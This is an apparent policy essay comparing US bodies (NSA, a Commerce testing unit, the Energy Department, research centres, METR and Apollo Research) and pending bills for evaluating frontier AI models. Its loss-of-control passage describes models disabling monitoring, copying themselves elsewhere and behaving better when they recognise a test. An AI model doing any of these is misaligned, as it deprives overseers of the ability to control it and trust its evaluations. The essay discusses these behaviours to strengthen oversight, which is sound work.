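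The people who hack best should probably measure how well a model can hack. But the NSA's skill at hacking gives it no special standing to decide how much hacking ability is too much, because that is a policy question.

A chemistry test released in October 2026 shows that government and industry can divide the work of testing AI models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the Commerce unit chose the subject and worked with the company Scale AI to write 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models and released the results. The models answered about half the questions accurately, and usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's head of policy said the government had to make the policy decisions.

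The public got these findings while the administration was still blocking the unit from publishing its own evaluations. But Scale sells testing services to companies as well as governments, so some of the developers it scores could be its customers.

### One model, three tests

When a developer finishes training a new model, the government may want to know whether the model can hack into well-defended computers, help someone make a biological weapon, or escape human control.

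| | Hacking | Biological weapons | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secrets | The NSA, which knows real attack methods and unfixed flaws | Specialists in several departments, including Defense and Homeland Security | The developer, which has the training records and logs |
| Who has the skill | The NSA, the Commerce unit, Britain's AI Security Institute and security companies | Biologists working with people who know how to test models | Independent assessors and the developer's own researchers |
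| Who has access | Whoever the developer admits, for up to 30 days under the order | Mainly the Commerce unit, through its voluntary agreements | The developer, and any assessors it lets in |
| Who has a conflicting interest | The NSA, which could use the model itself, and the developer | Mainly the developer | The developer, and assessors who want it to invite them back |

For the hacking test, the NSA could copy a well-defended network, include a flaw that isn't publicly known, and see whether the model gets in. If it does, the developer would want to know how, and the NSA might be unwilling to explain. Rozen (2026) reported in August that the White House had not immediately said what the government would measure or how it would report the results (*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

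The most direct biological test gives novices a laboratory task, lets half of them use the model, and compares the two groups. Suppose 5 percent succeed without the model and 10 percent succeed with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430 people

Nobody could run a laboratory trial with 860 novices in the weeks before a model's release, so a quick review has to rely on written questions like Scale's. Specialists then have to judge which correct answers would help an attacker, and some of what they know is secret. The government's own interests are less of a problem in testing for biological weapons than in testing for hacking, because the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and no agency has an official use for a model that helps make them.

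To test for loss of control, an assessor gives the model ordinary work in a simulated company and watches whether it disables its monitoring or tries to copy itself elsewhere. If it does neither in 1,000 independent runs, the assessor can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that performed a million tasks a day could misbehave 3,000 times daily. The model might also behave better when it recognizes a test. The developer's logs of real use cover far more runs, and an assessor who can read them during development learns more than one who receives the finished model for a month. Access to classified information adds little to this test, because the important secrets belong to the developer, not the government.

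The NSA is therefore the strongest candidate for only one of the three tests.

### Three bills

Congress has considered three quite different arrangements.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte and four colleagues introduced on June 18, would write the Commerce unit into law. The details below come from the House Science Committee's June 22 replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

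Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote a much broader proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They released the 269-page discussion draft to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put testing in the Energy Department.

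| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | The Commerce unit, inside NIST | The Commerce unit, outside NIST, and private auditors that it licenses | The Energy Department |
| Must developers take part? | No | Large developers must hire an auditor | Yes, above a threshold of computing power |
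| Can the examiner stop a release? | No | Not directly, but the unit can refer cases to the attorney general | Yes, until the model meets the criteria |
| Fines | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency rules | At least $1 million a day |
| Latest known step | Committee approval, June 2026 | Part of it introduced as a separate bill, July 2026 | Referral to committee, September 2025 |

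The House Science Committee approved the first bill 29 to 0. But the draft would also override many state AI laws, which, according to Transformer, all but ended its chances in this Congress. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the separate July bill, which keeps the audits and the transparency reports. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

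### The candidates compared

The table rates each candidate on the five parts of oversight capacity. The ratings are judgments, and those for bodies that do not exist yet are partly guesses.

| Candidate | Expertise | Access | Authority | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce unit today | Good, but only about 30 people | Voluntary | None over developers | Weak | Halted |
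| Commerce unit under the AI Security and Innovation Act | Somewhat better | Voluntary | None over developers, but a seat in White House meetings | Somewhat better | At the director's discretion |
| NSA | Best for hacking | Voluntary | Determines which models the order covers | Poor where it could exploit a flaw | Very little |
| Center under the intelligence director | Mostly borrowed | Voluntary | None yet | Poor for the same reason | Probably very little |
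| Energy Department | Best for nuclear weapons | Voluntary now, mandatory under the Senate bill | Strong under the Senate bill | Mixed | Mixed |
| CISA | Good on defense, but short of staff | Voluntary | Over civilian agencies, not developers | Good on software flaws | Good |
| Federally funded research centers | Good, with better pay than agencies | Through a sponsoring agency | None | From developers, but not from the sponsor | Depends on the sponsor |
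| METR and Apollo Research | Best for loss of control | Deepest, but by agreement | None | Fairly good | Good, with redactions |

### The Commerce unit

The unit has tested more frontier models than any other part of the government. Its main weakness is that it cannot protect its work from the administration. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on October 12 that three of its senior officials would start reporting to the White House's science and cyber directors. They make up a tenth of the staff and presumably include much of its leadership. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. But a Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited the two directors six months earlier to help manage the unit. If so, the White House did not simply take the unit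 away from a department that wanted to keep it.

NIST also has a second evaluation program, a service announced in July that grades models on data available nowhere else (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Because the test data is private, developers cannot train their models on the answers. The House bill directs the Commerce unit to avoid unnecessary duplication with NIST's other AI work, which is sensible because NIST has so few specialists.

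Several of the bill's provisions would address what went wrong in 2026. The White House would have to include the unit's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council. The unit would publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, whereas the order's threshold is classified. The unit could also make agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests.

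The provision on publication is weaker. It allows the director to publish evaluations but doesn't protect a director whose superiors object. The secretary of commerce would appoint the director, and nothing in the text would stop a president from removing a director after four days, as happened to Collin Burns.

The bill's confidentiality rule could cause more trouble. The unit could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no government body could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. This gives companies a reason to volunteer information, but the bill does not make clear whether the results of the unit's own tests on a borrowed model count as the developer's information. If they do, a developer could block publication of a bad result, and Commerce might be unable to use it to justify export controls. Congress could fix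 this by exempting the unit's test results from the rule.

Money is the other problem. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the unit's appropriation for 2026 but only a third more than the roughly $15 million it has including its loan. At the current cost of about $500,000 per employee, that would support 40 people, while the $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft would support 200. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the unit should perhaps get even more. According to Transformer, a House rule limited the amount to $20 million. If the bill passes, Congress will still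 have to appropriate the money separately.

The bill would let the unit hire 15 experts at up to the vice president's salary. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the 15-person limit. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, an earlier proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times that cap. Higher pay for 15 people would help, but the unit would still depend on people willing to take a large pay cut.

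Moving the unit out of NIST would probably change less than writing it into law. The draft would make it a separate center within Commerce, and the House bill would let the secretary study a similar move. A separate center might get more attention from the secretary, but it would lose some of the protection it gets from being part of a laboratory with its own rules for reviewing publications. It would also stay in a department whose job is to promote American business. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered the Energy, State or Defense departments instead because of that conflict of interest.

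### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute gives some idea of what a civilian tester could do with more support. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the Commerce unit's funding and more than three times its staff, so it has up to twice as much money per employee. Like the Commerce unit, it has no regulatory powers and depends on developers for access.

The UK AI Security Institute's connections to the rest of government are much better. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. These connections let it get a finding to the prime minister or consult people who know real attack methods without handing its tests over to an intelligence agency.

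The same connections limit its independence. The cyber security centre is part of GCHQ, which has the same conflict between its missions as the NSA. But Britain has less commercial reason to protect the largest developers, since most of them are American.

The public learns of the institute's findings partly through the developers' own safety reports, so the developers can choose which findings to mention. The United States could copy the institute's budget fairly easily, but the institute's influence might be harder to copy because it depends partly on who holds office and how much they trust the institute.

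### The NSA, the intelligence director and CISA

In the spring, the White House cyber office proposed a center under the director of national intelligence. Its one advantage over the NSA is that it would be outside the Pentagon, which has been fighting Anthropic in court. But it would still belong to the intelligence agencies and share their interest in exploiting flaws, and it would have to borrow most of its testers. If the purpose is to find out how well a model can hack, the NSA could do the work directly.

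CISA has the opposite interest, because its job is to help people fix flaws. It would be a good place to send a test's findings about vulnerable software, but it lost nearly a third of its staff in 2025, which makes it a poor choice to run the tests. The draft Great American AI Act would give it a job closer to its strengths. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA would work with the Commerce unit on open-source software security and award grants to developers of critical packages.

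### The Energy Department

The Energy Department has resources that the Commerce unit will not have soon. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill that never passed, counted more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at 17 national laboratories. The department also has classified computers for maintaining nuclear weapons, and its staff know which nuclear information a model must not reveal. However, most of those 40,000 people work on other subjects, and building weapons or supercomputers is different from testing a model's behavior.

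The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let the department require developers to take part in testing, which no current tester can do. The requirement would apply to developers whose systems pass a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, says these developers would have to disclose materials such as code, training data and the numbers that make up the trained model. They could not sell the model across state lines or abroad until it met the safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

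Mandatory access would solve the problem that a developer with a dangerous model may have the least reason to volunteer it. But a computing threshold would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it. The schedule is also very ambitious: according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the department would have to set up the program within 90 days of the bill becoming law. If good tests were not ready by then, the department would have to hold up harmless models or approve dangerous ones on weak evidence.

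The Energy Department also has a conflict of interest, because it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and would be judging its partners' products. This conflict is less serious than the NSA's, but moving testing from Commerce to Energy would not remove commercial interests.

### Federally funded research centers

Universities or nonprofits usually run federally funded research and development centers under long-term government contracts. These centers can pay higher salaries than government offices and, in principle, have no products to sell. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed two ways to use them.

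An October 2026 proposal by Mingyan Liu would have the Pentagon designate existing centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors under the order. Agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal program for approving cloud services. The order sets no criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model, so under the proposal NIST would publish them after consulting the NSA and CISA.

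These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so they could start fairly soon, and they would have no financial reason to please AI companies. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost. A bigger weakness is that the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, would choose the centers that check the NSA, so the centers would have a financial reason to please the Pentagon.

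The earlier proposal avoids this by having Commerce sponsor a new center, the National AI Laboratory. A small version would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example for a full version is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. According to the proposal, the institute's AI work focuses on defense, not on comprehensive testing of frontier models. That is a reason for caution about the October plan, although the order's tests cover only hacking, which is closer to the institute's work.

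Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, so a new one announced in January 2027 might open in mid-2028. According to the proposal itself, agencies have also sometimes managed such centers too closely or let their missions expand. The existing centers are better for hacking tests that the government needs soon, while a Commerce laboratory would make more sense as a long-term source of expertise for the Commerce unit.

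### Independent assessors

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, specialize in the kind of test to which the government can contribute the least secret information. In autumn 2026 they got better access than most outsiders had ever had.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements OpenAI made in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact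 confidential information and ask for delays.

METR soon used its position to criticize. On October 20 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that readers could not check because they were missing from the public version.

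A bank cannot refuse its examiners, but an AI company that lets assessors in voluntarily can decline to renew the arrangement. An assessor might therefore soften a report, even without being asked, to keep the access that makes its work valuable.

The Great American AI Act draft would give auditors a legal right of access. Developers with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it unredacted records and access to staff. A developer could impose narrow security restrictions, but the auditor would have to describe any important limits in its report. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk covers all three dangers in the example above: a model that helps make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

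The developer would still choose its auditor, so an auditor that wants repeat business would have a reason to be lenient, as accounting firms do with the companies they audit. The Commerce unit would limit this by enforcing rules on conflicts of interest and revoking licenses. It would need enough experts of its own to recognize a bad audit. NIST had too few when it relied on the NSA for the flawed random number generator.

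Developers would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. The unit could refer cases to the attorney general, but the draft also includes the House bill's ban on using a developer's information to regulate that developer. Congress would have to reconcile the two provisions. The center would close after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the first audits would not be due until a year after the law passed.

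### One lead agency or several

A single lead agency would be simpler for developers. An unreleased model may be worth billions of dollars, and every additional body that holds a copy gives spies another target. If each holder has a 1 percent chance of losing the model in a year, independently of the others, five holders have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one loss. A lead agency could also run all the tests on the same version of the model, meet one deadline, and be clearly responsible for a careless test. If several agencies shared the work, each might leave the hard parts to the others.

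But one agency can lead while others do part of the work. The developer could keep the model in one secure place and let specialists come to it. The Commerce unit chaired the TRAINS taskforce, while the weapons and intelligence agencies supplied experts. A lead that set the tests, ran them and kept the results secret would be more dangerous, because the government would miss whatever the lead missed.

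Dividing the work among several bodies would match each test to the people best able to run it. The NSA could test models' hacking abilities, the Energy Department's laboratories could advise on nuclear weapons, and independent assessors could test for loss of control. The bodies could also catch one another's mistakes, provided they did not all use the same methods.

The usual objection to dividing the work is that it is slow and gives each participant a chance to obstruct. The 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA showed how serious that can be. The government could reduce the risk by setting a deadline and letting each tester report separately, so that none could hold up another's findings. Some delay would remain, but a short one seems worth accepting for a model that might do catastrophic harm, though not for a minor update to a model already tested.

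If Congress provides the money, the Commerce unit is the best suited to lead on arranging access and publishing results, because it already has the agreements and publishing is part of NIST's normal work. At $20 million a year, it would probably be too small to lead well. The Energy Department, with its much larger staff, would then be a reasonable alternative, especially if Congress wants testing to be mandatory.

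Neither body should decide alone whether a developer may release a model. That decision requires weighing the model's benefits against its dangers, and an elected government should answer for that judgment. If the testers made the decision, anyone who wanted a particular outcome would have a reason to pressure them to change the score.
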